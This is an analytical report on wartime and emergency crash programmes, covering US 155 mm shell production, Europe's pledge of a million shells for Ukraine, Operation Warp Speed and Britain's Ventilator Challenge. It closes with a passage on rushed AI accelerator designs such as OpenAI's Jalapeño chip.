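A 155 mm round has several parts that come from different factories. One plant forges a steel bar into a hollow body and machines it to size. Another fills the body with explosive and packs it. Others make the fuze and the propelling charge, a bag of propellant that burns behind the shell and drives it out of the gun. Since a gun crew needs all of them, the slowest part sets the limit:

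usable rounds per month = the smallest of (bodies, filled shells, propelling charges, fuzes)

If the Army can fill 140,000 shells a month but has bodies for only 71,000, it can make at most 71,000.

**Forging.** The inspector general found that steel shell bodies were "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 rounds (Army Times, 2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

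| Plant | Monthly goal for bodies | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

Mesquite was the largest failure. In November 2022 the Army hired General Dynamics, which already ran the Scranton plant, to build it. According to Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, the company planned to adapt equipment for an older shell, the M107, to make the longer and heavier M795. Officials knew the process was unproven, but the equipment was available and they expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines. They also hired General Dynamics without inviting other companies to compete.

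The project was behind within seven months. The Army held an opening ceremony in May 2024, threatened to cancel the contract in June 2025, and ordered work to stop that August. By then it had spent $469 million. General Dynamics has since agreed to finish the plant with its own money, and will reportedly spend $200 million and replace equipment from Repkon, a Turkish company. The Army now expects 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite instead of 30,000, and wants other suppliers to make another 9,000 by December 2028. The inspector general noted that the Army had not explained how the plant, which had produced nothing, would reach its new goal.

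Most American ammunition plants date from the Second World War and make one product in huge quantities, so they are inefficient when orders are small. Mesquite's new lines were also meant to solve this problem by switching between calibres, from 60 mm mortar rounds to 155 mm shells, with little delay. That flexibility would be valuable in peacetime, but it made an urgent project harder. The buyers of MRAPs had instead cut their requirements to what the troops needed first.

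Mesquite accounts for less than half of the gap between 36,000 and 100,000. Scranton was 20,000 short because it had trouble upgrading old equipment while the plant was running. Together, the four plants made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished rounds, so bodies may not have been the only limit in March.

**Explosives.** The Army has had more success with plants that fill shells. With a modernised plant in Iowa and new ones in Kansas and Arkansas, it expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. The plants are fairly cheap. The Kansas plant cost $36 million to set up and can fill 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The explosive itself is harder to obtain. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has since relied on imports. The Army did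 not order a new TNT plant until November 2024, and it will take several years to build. Starting production of explosives and propellants takes a long time even when funding is available, according to an Army official cited in Roaten's *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*.

In October 2025 Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition production, said that propelling charges had quickly become the limit on shell production. The modern charge needs a grade of nitrocellulose, its main ingredient, that no American plant could make. The Army was importing it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada while European governments were trying to buy propellant for their own shells. Reim's office restarted production of an older charge that uses a different grade, so it does not compete for the same supplies, and opened plants for it in Illinois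 and Florida.

**Machines and qualification.** New plants need forging presses and other specialised machines that only a few foreign companies make, with long waiting lists. A plant with running machines must then pass first-article tests, in which the Army measures and fires some of its first shells before accepting the rest. Shortening these tests is risky because a shell with a flaw in its steel or explosive can go off inside the gun. The Canadian plant opened in autumn 2024, completed the tests about a year later, and was still at only two-thirds of its goal in March 2026.

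Solving one of these problems tends to expose another. Firing more shells wears out more howitzer barrels, and *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now fears the only government plant making them cannot keep up.

Under the Army's own plan, production of shell bodies would not reach the target of 100,000 a month until December 2028, more than three years after the original deadline. The three working plants will make 71,000 a month if Scranton and Ingersoll reach their goals. Mesquite's revised 20,000 would bring this to 91,000, and the other 9,000 would come that December. The Army hopes to exceed 100,000 rounds in 2027, but this is based on its capacity to fill shells, which it can use only if it has enough bodies.

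### The lack of long-term orders

A company that builds a shell plant needs orders for many years to recover the cost, but governments mostly want shells during a war. Before 2022 the Pentagon bought so few shells that suppliers had no reason to keep spare capacity, and some stopped production. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress provided about $5.5 billion over three years, much of it through emergency spending bills that did not commit the government to later purchases.

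This problem has continued. Defense Daily's *Senate Defense Appropriators See ‘Risk’ With Army’s Reconciliation Plan* quotes senators who wanted years of consistent funding and complained that barely a third of the Army's planned 2027 munitions spending was in its regular budget. *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that GAO warned in November 2026 that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking production and funding to its needs.

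The Pentagon has a reason to hesitate over guaranteeing ten years of orders, which could leave it with plants for a weapon it no longer wants, as happened with surplus aircraft factories in the Second World War. Small drones now do some of the work that artillery did in 2022, and Reim said the Army had "gotten it wrong 100 percent of the time" in predicting what the next war would need. But without some guarantee, the companies bear that risk and build less.

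### Europe's million shells

In March 2023, EU governments promised to send Ukraine one million artillery rounds within 12 months. They planned to start with their own stocks, then place joint orders and subsidise factories. By January 2024 they had delivered about 330,000, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, expected 524,000 by the deadline. They reached one million around the end of 2024, about nine months late.

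The promise had come 13 months into the war, and a year was too short to build shell or propellant plants. The governments could therefore supply only what they already owned or could take from existing production. Their stocks were low, and Borrell said about 40% of European production was going to customers outside the EU. The European Commission had proposed a power, similar to the American one, to impose priority orders on manufacturers, but the governments removed it from the law. It was one of the few measures that could have worked within the year, though the governments may have been right that it would damage companies' reputations with foreign buyers.

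Europe has since added a lot of forging capacity. According to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), production of explosives and propellant was growing more slowly as of November 2026, and deliveries were still far below the capacity that companies had announced. Europe can therefore make more shell bodies than it can fill, while the United States is on course to have more filling capacity than shell bodies to fill.

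### Time to decide and time to deliver

The table separates the two delays. The decision delay runs from the first urgent request or the invasion to the first large contracts or, for Europe, to the promise.

| Programme | Months to decide | Progress after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| MRAPs | 23, or more than 26 to top priority | More than 1,000 a month after 11 months |
| American 155 mm shells | 9 | 36% of the monthly target after 40 months |
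| European shells for Ukraine | 13 | About half the promised total after 12 months |

The dates are debatable. If the count starts from the report on Somalia, the United States took 13 years to decide on mine-resistant trucks. Shell production was slow partly because governments had let plants age and suppliers close before the invasion. Keeping spare capacity in 2015 would have looked wasteful, but it would have shortened the delivery delay in 2022.

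Still, the difference in delivery is too large for the choice of dates to explain. SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009) reports that GAO credited the MRAP programme's success to proven technology, minimal requirements, strong competition and government control of the final fitting-out. The shell programme also had proven technology, since armies have made 155 mm shells for over a century, but at Mesquite it lacked a proven way to manufacture them and a second company ready to take over.

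The trucks could also draw on commercial industry, an advantage that better management could not have given the shells. An MRAP shares engines, axles and much of its assembly work with commercial trucks, so manufacturers could use existing factories, and a priority order could move civilian or less urgent work aside. Very little civilian industry forges artillery shells or makes military propellant, so a priority order would have freed little capacity, and expanding production required new plants.

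## Operation Warp Speed

The Pentagon bought mine-resistant trucks that companies had already developed, and the Army wanted more of a shell it had used for decades, but nobody had a vaccine against Covid-19 when it spread in early 2020. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of its health and defence departments to develop, test and manufacture one. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the science, and General Gustave Perna, who had run Army logistics, led operations. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, reports that the programme's designers had the Manhattan Project in mind, though it also resembled the Office of Scientific Research and Development in backing many companies at once.

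### Eleven months or 27 years

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. On 11 December, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. New vaccines usually take ten years or more, and the previous record was four, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*.

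The first steps were the fastest. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, Moderna, a small American company, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January and gave it to the first volunteer 63 days later, on 16 March. Operation Warp Speed began two months after that first dose.

Moderna and BioNTech could work this quickly because other people had already solved the hardest problems. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike. Both companies' vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the spike. The vaccinated person's cells make copies of it, and the immune system learns to recognise it. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the inventions behind these vaccines. The tiny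 fat particles that carry mRNA into cells grew out of research in the 1960s. In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made mRNA that did not cause severe inflammation. Other researchers, studying why a vaccine against a different respiratory virus had failed in 1966, found that surface proteins like the spike change shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and that a vaccine works better if it copies the earlier shape. They worked out that shape for a human coronavirus in 2016.

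Scientists first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, 27 years before the technology reached the public. The US government spent at least $337 million on directly related research before the pandemic, about 1% of the $31.9 billion it had spent on mRNA Covid-19 vaccines by March 2022. The true cost of the research was higher, because the $337 million excludes private investment, foreign governments' money and $5.9 billion in less closely related American grants.

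Nobody can say exactly how much of the speed came from this earlier work, but other crash programmes suggest it was essential. D'Souza and colleagues describe an American commission in the Second World War that developed a flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Wartime programmes against anthrax and other poorly understood diseases failed. By 2020, researchers had spent about $15 billion looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one.

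### Choosing the candidates

Officials disagreed about how many vaccines to support. Some wanted as many as possible, to improve the odds of success, and others feared that this would spread the programme's attention too thinly. De Notaristefani (2022), who was in charge of manufacturing for the programme, writes in *Operation Warp Speed* that the second group won. The programme chose three types of vaccine and two candidates of each type. Pfizer and Moderna made the mRNA candidates. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a viral vector, a harmless virus that carries the instructions for making the spike protein into cells. The candidates from Novavax and from Sanofi, which worked with GSK, contained the protein itself, and several licensed vaccines already used this protein-based method.

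Mixing vaccine types reduced the risk that all the candidates would fail for the same reason. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 20 vaccines in development at the time. The four with the best individual prospects each had a 28.8% chance of success. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74%. But three of the four used killed virus, so a problem with that method could make all three fail, and the probability in the model is 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6% chance by itself.

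The mRNA vaccines were authorised first, although some scientists had doubted that such vaccines would ever be practical. About 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received one. The table shows contract values as of March 2021 from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), with authorisation dates added.

| Company | Type | Federal contracts | Doses ordered | FDA authorisation |
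|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $5.97 billion | 300 million | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $5.89 billion | 300 million | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.46 billion | 100 million | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | 300 million | None |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $2.07 billion | 100 million | None |
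| Merck/IAVI (outside the programme) | Viral vector | $38 million | None | None; abandoned January 2021 |

The contracts add up to about $18.2 billion. Roughly $4.9 billion of that, or 27%, was for vaccines that the FDA never authorised or that arrived after most Americans had been vaccinated. Some of this spending was still useful, because other countries used AstraZeneca's vaccine widely. Official accounts put the cost of the whole programme at $18 billion, but D'Souza and colleagues cite two senior officials who suggest $26–30 billion.

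### Which stages overlapped

The next table compares ordinary practice with what the companies did in 2020, based mainly on GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

| Stage | Ordinary practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Mostly before human trials | At least three of six companies began human trials before finishing some of them |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | Fewer than 100 volunteers | Kept, sometimes combined with phase 2 |
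| Phase 2 trial, for early signs of effectiveness | Dozens to hundreds of volunteers | Overlapped with the other phases |
| Phase 3 trial, for effectiveness and safety | Hundreds to thousands of volunteers | About 30,000 to 44,000 volunteers |
| Large-scale production | After the trials | During the trials |
| FDA decision | Full licence, usually with at least six months of safety data | Emergency authorisation, with about two months |

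Companies normally wait for good results from one trial phase before starting the next, because each phase costs more than the last. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains that government money let companies run phases in parallel. One company told GAO that it would usually spend six months reviewing phase 2 results before moving to phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1.

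Companies also relied on safety data from other vaccines made by the same method. One company had more than ten earlier animal studies and decided it did not need new ones. Another did not look for the smallest dose that worked, and admitted that it might be giving people more than they needed. That saved testing time, but a larger dose means fewer doses from each batch, which matters when vaccine is scarce.

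By law, the FDA can issue an emergency authorisation if a product may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. For these vaccines, the FDA asked for much more, including clear phase 3 results and a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. A two-month follow-up covers the six weeks in which most vaccine side effects appear. The FDA saved time by reviewing data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

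The trials could not detect very rare side effects. After the rollout began, health officials counted 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. About 22,000 people received that vaccine in the trial, most of them twice, so at that rate researchers would have expected about half a case. A longer trial would not have helped, because most of these reactions happen within 15 minutes of the injection. Finding them reliably would have taken hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

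### Why the efficacy trials finished quickly

The phase 3 trials were the most important stage that nobody cut. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people, Johnson & Johnson a similar number and Moderna about 30,000. Half of Pfizer's volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, without knowing which, and then went about their lives while researchers counted the Covid-19 cases in each group. By the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of the expected cases (1 − 8/162).

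A trial like this ends when enough people have fallen ill, so its length depends on how common the disease is. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases are in the placebo group, and:

months needed ≈ cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

If researchers need 150 cases and 0.5% of the 15,000 people on placebo fall ill each month, the trial takes two months. If the disease is ten times rarer, it takes 20 months. More volunteers also shorten the wait, which is one reason to pay for a very large trial.

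*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes fears early in the pandemic that vaccines would be difficult to test if countries brought the virus under control. The United States did not control it, and infections surged in the autumn. Pfizer announced an early result based on 94 cases on 9 November and the final result, based on 170 cases, nine days later. By then the trial had plenty of cases, and the FDA's requirement for two months of safety data determined how soon Pfizer could apply for authorization.

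Governed accelerators would have no natural equivalent of a surge in infections. A government could pay more teams to attack a chip at the same time, but it would not know how many flaws existed or when the teams had searched enough.

### Making doses before the results

The programme paid for production while the trials were still running. On 5 August 2020, for example, the government agreed to pay Johnson & Johnson about $1 billion for 100 million doses, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. The company did not begin its phase 3 trial until late September. Since nobody knew which vaccines would work, de Notaristefani's team tried to give each one enough capacity to supply the whole country.

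This was easiest for the mRNA vaccines, because their production lines are quicker to build and both companies had already started building them. For the other four candidates, the United States did not have enough factories. The programme found five plants, two of which had to make two vaccines each. Years earlier, the government had also paid two companies to build plants for such an emergency, but the plants were unfinished, lacked most of their equipment and had no staff.

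Supplies were also short, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had taken a week before the pandemic. By December, officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, and they worked with the FDA to avoid causing shortages of other medicines. They also sped up visas for foreign technicians and sent equipment on Army cargo planes. When police stopped a convoy of oversized ventilation units over a holiday weekend, officials arranged permits and escorts through four states to avoid a three-day delay. De Notaristefani writes that hiring and training workers was the hardest thing to speed up.

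Even with this help, manufacturing stayed on the critical path. In the autumn of 2020, plants were still approving equipment and running test batches, which left little time to build stocks before the FDA's decision. By the end of the year, companies had shipped or prepared about 30 million doses, enough to give two doses to fewer than 5% of Americans.

The programme's target was 300 million doses, but accounts of the deadline differ. GAO quotes a goal of having the first doses by January 2021, which the programme met. Other accounts say that all 300 million were due by then, in which case it delivered about a tenth of the target. Output then grew quickly, to 63.7 million doses by the end of January and more than 200 million by the end of March. Authorisation came 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, but vaccinating a large part of the population took well over a year.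 De Notaristefani thinks that only factories ready before the pandemic could have made a real difference.

### Contamination at the Emergent plant

The worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, which the programme had assigned to make both viral-vector vaccines. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what went wrong. In April 2020 FDA inspectors found that the plant was not training employees properly and had weak protection against contamination. The government gave Emergent a $628 million contract the next month. In June Emergent's head of manufacturing wrote privately that it was "a huge understatement" to say the company's quality department had room to improve.

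Emergent then staffed the plant largely with temporary workers, most of whom had little or no experience making medicines. Microbes spoiled several batches that autumn. In February 2021 workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with AstraZeneca's, and Johnson & Johnson's tests detected the contamination in March. Also that February, shortly before FDA inspectors toured the plant, employees removed labels warning of a possible quality problem from two containers.

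The government halted production in April 2021. Emergent restarted it in August, but every dose it made after that was eventually lost. By August 2022, 525 million doses had been wasted, according to the subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). That is more than the 400 million the United States had ordered from the two companies. The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract.

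The plant's failure delayed two vaccines but had a limited effect on Americans. De Notaristefani says a working plant would not have changed supply in the first two months, and Pfizer and Moderna soon had plenty of doses. The loss mattered more in countries still waiting for vaccine.

Haste caused only some of Emergent's problems. Its managers had known about the poor quality systems for years, and the plant kept failing after a four-month pause to fix them. But officials were in a hurry and had few alternatives, so they hired a company they knew was not ready. They then had it make two similar vaccines in the same plant. The report's criticism of the administration came from a rival party, but much of the evidence comes from Emergent's own emails. The FDA official responsible for vaccines also admitted that his agency had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience would be enough.

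### What did the programme add?

Pfizer took no federal money to develop its vaccine, the first to be authorised. Valverde (2020), in *How Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed*, explains that its contract was to sell doses once the FDA had authorised them. The government signed that contract, worth almost $2 billion, in July 2020. By then Pfizer and BioNTech had been working on the vaccine for months, and BioNTech had received public grants and loans, according to *Which roads lead to access?*. The companies began their phase 3 trial less than a week after the contract was signed. A trial of that size takes more than a week to organise, so the first authorisation would probably have come at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed.

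The contract may still have increased the number of doses. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* argues that such agreements gave companies a strong signal of demand. A guaranteed buyer made it less risky for Pfizer to expand its factories before it had results, though it would still have lost the money it spent on them if the vaccine failed.

Moderna depended on the government much more. It had never brought a product to market, and Lalani and colleagues find that the government spent almost $1.8 billion on its clinical trials. A promise to buy doses would have been an expensive substitute. If a company must spend $1 billion on a vaccine with a 21.6% chance of success, it needs to expect a profit of about $4.6 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.216) if the vaccine works. A grant costs the government only $1 billion, but that money is lost if the vaccine fails. Moderna's vaccine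 was authorised a week after Pfizer's, and the government had ordered the same number of doses from each company. Without federal support, Americans might have had only about half as much vaccine in early 2021.

Economists have found very large benefits from the programme, but most of their estimates measure the value of the vaccines, some of which would have existed without it. D'Souza and colleagues cite one estimate that vaccines funded by the programme prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months. In *Vaccinations and the Economic Recovery in 2021*, testimony published by the Mercatus Center, an economist who had advised the White House to support about three times as many candidates gave the programme a significant share of the credit, but not all of it.

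The value of having vaccine sooner is a more useful measure of the programme itself. If building factories before the trial results made vaccine capacity available three months earlier, the benefit to the United States was $390 billion according to an early draft by D'Souza and Snyder, and $360 billion according to later slides by D'Souza and colleagues. The three months are an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual time saved. But under either estimate, each day was worth about $4 billion, so even if the programme cost $30 billion, it would have paid for itself by bringing supply forward by eight days.

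## Emergency ventilators in 2020

Operation Warp Speed's vaccines were all new, but governments rushing to obtain mechanical ventilators in the same months had more choice. Hospitals had used these machines, which take over a patient's breathing, for decades, so a government could order more of an approved model, have one adapted for a new factory, or pay for a new design. Britain tried all three at once through its Ventilator Challenge, which produced about 15,000 machines. Almost all were produced after the first wave of Covid-19 had peaked, and none came from a new design.

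### The estimated need

In early March 2020, planners in Britain's National Health Service thought they might need 90,000 beds with ventilators in a reasonable worst case. A survey of English hospitals found at most 7,400 machines, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). By 13 March the health department had bought everything its usual suppliers could offer. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, started the Ventilator Challenge that day, and on 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked about 60 companies to help.

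The estimate soon fell sharply, to 17,500 by 24 March and 6,200 by 8 April, according to a parliamentary committee's findings in WiredGov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*. The expected need was therefore shrinking while companies were still designing the machines.

The government's open appeal for help had also brought in some 5,300 offers by early May. Officials thought only 40 of the first 700 were worth following up, according to *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the official inquiry's findings on pandemic purchasing. The head of the programme said that sorting through them "nearly broke the back of the team".

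### Three routes in Britain

Webster (2025), a Cabinet Office official who helped run the Challenge, described each of 17 designs to the inquiry as new, adapted or existing. The table groups them by route.

| Route | Designs pursued | Designs bought | Machines delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of an existing machine | 5 | 3 | About 3,500 |
| Adapted machine | 4 | 1 | About 11,700 |
| New design | 8 | 0 | 0 |

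The distinction between adapted and new machines is a little blurred, because the successful adapted machine, from the small Oxfordshire company Penlon, was a new product assembled from parts of approved ones.

**Existing machines.** Existing ventilators were delivered first because they already had approval. Smiths Medical made the ParaPac, a ventilator used in ambulances, and had produced 200 for the programme by about the middle of April, according to Research Professional News' *Firm's withdrawal from Ventilator Challenge raises questions about scheme management*. But Smiths delivered only about 1,500 in total, although on 23 March the Cabinet Office had committed to buying 5,000. Much of the early difficulty was over legal liability. Smiths was to share production with aerospace companies that had never made a medical device, and it objected to being liable if a ventilator failed. Hallett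 found that the long negotiation made Smiths' partners slow to commit. The government agreed to cover the risk on 13 April and placed its formal order on 29 May, by which time it needed fewer machines.

Another manufacturer, Breas Medical, expanded its own production and supplied 2,000 ventilators of two existing types. They cost about £4,000 each, the lowest unit cost in the programme.

A ventilator that already had approval could still be unsuitable. The first model the health department bought abroad was a Chinese transport ventilator, the Shangri-La 510S, which appeared to meet the regulations. Doctors at one hospital group warned that using it could kill patients. The department withdrew it on 19 April, a few weeks after it arrived, and lost about £1.2 million after a partial refund.

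Penlon, which made anaesthesia equipment, adapted existing products into an emergency ventilator called the ESO2. Within five days of Johnson's appeal, it had combined an anaesthesia machine, an anaesthesia ventilator and a breathing circuit, all already approved. *Witness Statement of Mary Patricia Ryan, Penlon Limited* (Ryan, 2025) gives the later dates. The government chose the design on 21 March and ordered 15,000 machines in two batches that month. The medicines regulator approved it for exceptional use on 15 April, after laboratory tests and a trial on patients. This allowed hospitals to use it without the CE mark, the normal European safety certificate. The ESO2 gained the CE mark on 25 June, and Penlon had delivered 11,683 machines by 5 July.

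The ESO2 had a prototype in five days, but took a month to reach approval and almost four months to reach useful numbers.

Penlon normally built 500 to 700 ventilators a year and now had to build about 400 a day. It kept control of the design and the final checks, while a group of larger companies made sub-assemblies. McLaren, the racing-car maker, ran the purchasing. Ford, a major customer of Honeywell, used its influence to get a closed Honeywell factory in Mexico reopened for one part. The partners had to learn Penlon's quality procedures, and the regulator had to approve their factories as well as the machine. Penlon's paper records also slowed production until it replaced them with tablets. Deliveries still averaged fewer than 150 a day between approval and early July.

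In September the health department asked for an extra breathing mode, and between October and December Penlon upgraded all 11,683 ventilators in a temporary factory inside an NHS warehouse. This was fairly easy because most of them had never left storage. Retrofitting AI accelerators already running in customers' data centres would be much harder.

The companies that worked on new designs included the vacuum cleaner maker Dyson, the defence company BAE Systems, and a group of Formula 1 teams. On 26 March, Dyson insiders told the BBC that their prototype had been tested on humans and was "ready to go". The regulator never approved it. Dyson had agreed to bear its own costs, and the government paid it nothing.

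### A specification that changed

Some of the new designs failed because the government changed its requirements. Ramani Moonesinghe, a senior NHS doctor, and her husband, an engineer, wrote the first specification in one working day. It was very basic because officials expected to need huge numbers of machines within weeks. The regulator revised it as doctors learned more about the disease, and the fourth and final version, on 10 April, put more emphasis on advanced features such as assisted breathing. By then officials also expected to need fewer machines, so the programme could wait for better ones.

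Webster says the simpler new designs generally could not meet the later requirements. The Cabinet Office stopped paying for the Formula 1 teams' machine within days of the change. Ministers ended two more new designs on 24 April. They kept the other five going until early May in case Penlon and Smiths could not get enough parts. Penlon, for example, was short of touch screens. When officials recommended stopping the five, they said some were very close to meeting the clinical need but would not be approved in time, and that the programme could reach its target without them.

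The Cabinet Office believed that all five could have met the standard eventually. The regulator told the National Audit Office that approval normally takes 18 to 24 months, so coming close in seven weeks was impressive engineering, though still too slow for the first wave.

### The cost of backing everyone

The Cabinet Office issued letters promising to buy ventilators if they won approval, and agreed to cover most companies' reasonable costs in the meantime, including parts and factory space. Like the American government with vaccines, it spent money before knowing whether the products would succeed. Webster estimates that Britain would have had about 100,000 ventilators if every design had succeeded.

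The programme cost about £277 million. About £150 million paid for ventilators, and £113 million went on designs, parts and factory capacity for machines the government did not buy. The £113 million covers both adapted and new designs, and includes £11 million for a cancelled order of extra Penlon machines. Even with these losses, each ventilator delivered cost £18,300 on average, compared with £22,300 for those the health department bought on the world market. But the imports included more capable intensive-care machines, so the lower average does not show that the Challenge was better value.

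### Car makers in the United States

In each of the two best-known American projects, a car maker built a ventilator that a small company had already designed. The FDA made this easier on 24 March 2020 with an emergency authorisation that could cover modified ventilators.

General Motors (GM) worked with Ventec, a small manufacturer in Washington state whose machine combined ventilation with four other functions. They removed the other functions, and GM found parts in volume through its suppliers and converted an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The US health department announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines on 8 April. The first machines reached hospitals about nine days later, and GM finished the order on schedule around the end of August.

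Ford's partner, GE Healthcare, licensed a simple ventilator from Airon, a Florida company that was making about three a day. The ventilator ran on compressed gas and needed no electricity. The $336 million contract, announced on 16 April, was for 50,000 machines by 13 July. Ford built them at a parts plant in Michigan and finished at the end of August, about seven weeks late.

Together the two projects made 80,000 ventilators in under five months. That was much faster than Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run, but a ventilator has only a few hundred parts, far fewer than a bomber. The GM machines cost about $16,300 each and the Ford machines about $6,700, though the Ford design could do less for a very sick patient.

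The number of Americans in hospital with Covid-19 first peaked in the second half of April, so nearly all these machines arrived too late for that wave. The government put most of them into its national stockpile. They were available before the much larger wave the following winter.

### Deliveries and the peak

British deliveries were late in the same way. The table compares the number of ventilators available to the NHS with the government's estimates and targets.

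| Date in 2020 | Estimate or target | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 13 April | 17,500 (worst case for England) | 10,900 |
| 30 April | 18,000 | 11,500 |
| 30 June | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 August | 30,000 (due 30 June) | 30,000 |

Searching and borrowing did far more than manufacturing to prepare for the first peak. About 200 of the 10,900 machines available in mid-April came from the Challenge. The health department had bought another 400 and borrowed 1,200 from private hospitals and other owners. Officials had also found machines they hadn't known they had, including about 1,000 at veterinary surgeries, according to Webster.

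The NHS got through that peak because far fewer patients needed ventilators than planners had feared. Around 14 April, English hospitals had 6,818 ventilator beds in operation and were using 3,880 of them, including 1,031 for patients without Covid-19. The lockdown had slowed infections, and doctors were finding that many patients did well with less invasive treatment, such as oxygen delivered under pressure through a mask. Meg Hillier, who chaired the parliamentary committee, told BBC News that "we were lucky". If the estimate of 24 March had been right, the country would have been short of at least 6,600 machines.

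The targets for the end of April and June were meant to prepare for a second wave. By mid-September the NHS had taken only about 2,150 of the new machines, and the rest were in warehouses. When the second wave peaked in January 2021, about 4,000 Covid-19 patients were on ventilators across the UK, more than in April but far fewer than the number of machines the NHS had before the Challenge. The reserve was still a sensible precaution, because nobody could have known how many ventilators the second wave would require when the government placed its orders.

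### New designs against existing ones

The British results favour starting from a working design. Every ventilator the government bought from the Challenge came from an existing design. Penlon's adapted machine made up more than three-quarters of them, far outselling the fully approved ones, so approval was clearly not the only obstacle. Penlon had willing partners and early orders, while Smiths spent weeks arguing over liability.

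The fact that none of the eight new designs succeeded is weaker evidence against new designs than it appears. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, all eight would fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). Their chances were also linked, because one change to the specification hurt most of them at once, and the government stopped several when it no longer needed them. A longer emergency might have given a new design time to succeed. But the successful machines did not all have to meet the same standard, and Penlon's first ventilators entered service under an emergency approval. Ventilators are also a mature product whose basic function engineers understood well, whereas a new kind of device might have no approved parts to build on.

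John Manners-Bell, a supply-chain expert who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought the large manufacturers would have helped more by finding scarce components for existing ventilator companies than by developing their own machines. That would probably have produced more ventilators by June, but it would also have left the government with fewer backups if Penlon had run out of parts.

Hallett recommends preparing blueprints for critical equipment before the next pandemic, so that regulators can review the specifications, governments can store scarce parts and companies can settle their liability in advance. This would have spared Smiths much of its delay. It might not have prevented the changes to the specification, because in 2019 nobody knew what kind of breathing support Covid-19 patients would need.

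## AI chips designed or altered in a hurry

Every ventilator that Britain bought through its emergency programme in 2020 was an existing machine or an adaptation of one. AI chip companies have recently tried both new designs and adaptations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed a new accelerator called Jalapeño in record time, and Nvidia has altered existing accelerators several times to satisfy export rules.

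Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished AI models and does not train new ones. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom, which also helps Google make its custom chips. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes that no advanced custom chip has ever been developed faster.

### Jalapeño's schedule

OpenAI's count of nine months leaves out some early work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the project began in mid-2024 and took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI therefore spent about seven months recruiting a team, and presumably deciding what to build, before the nine months began.

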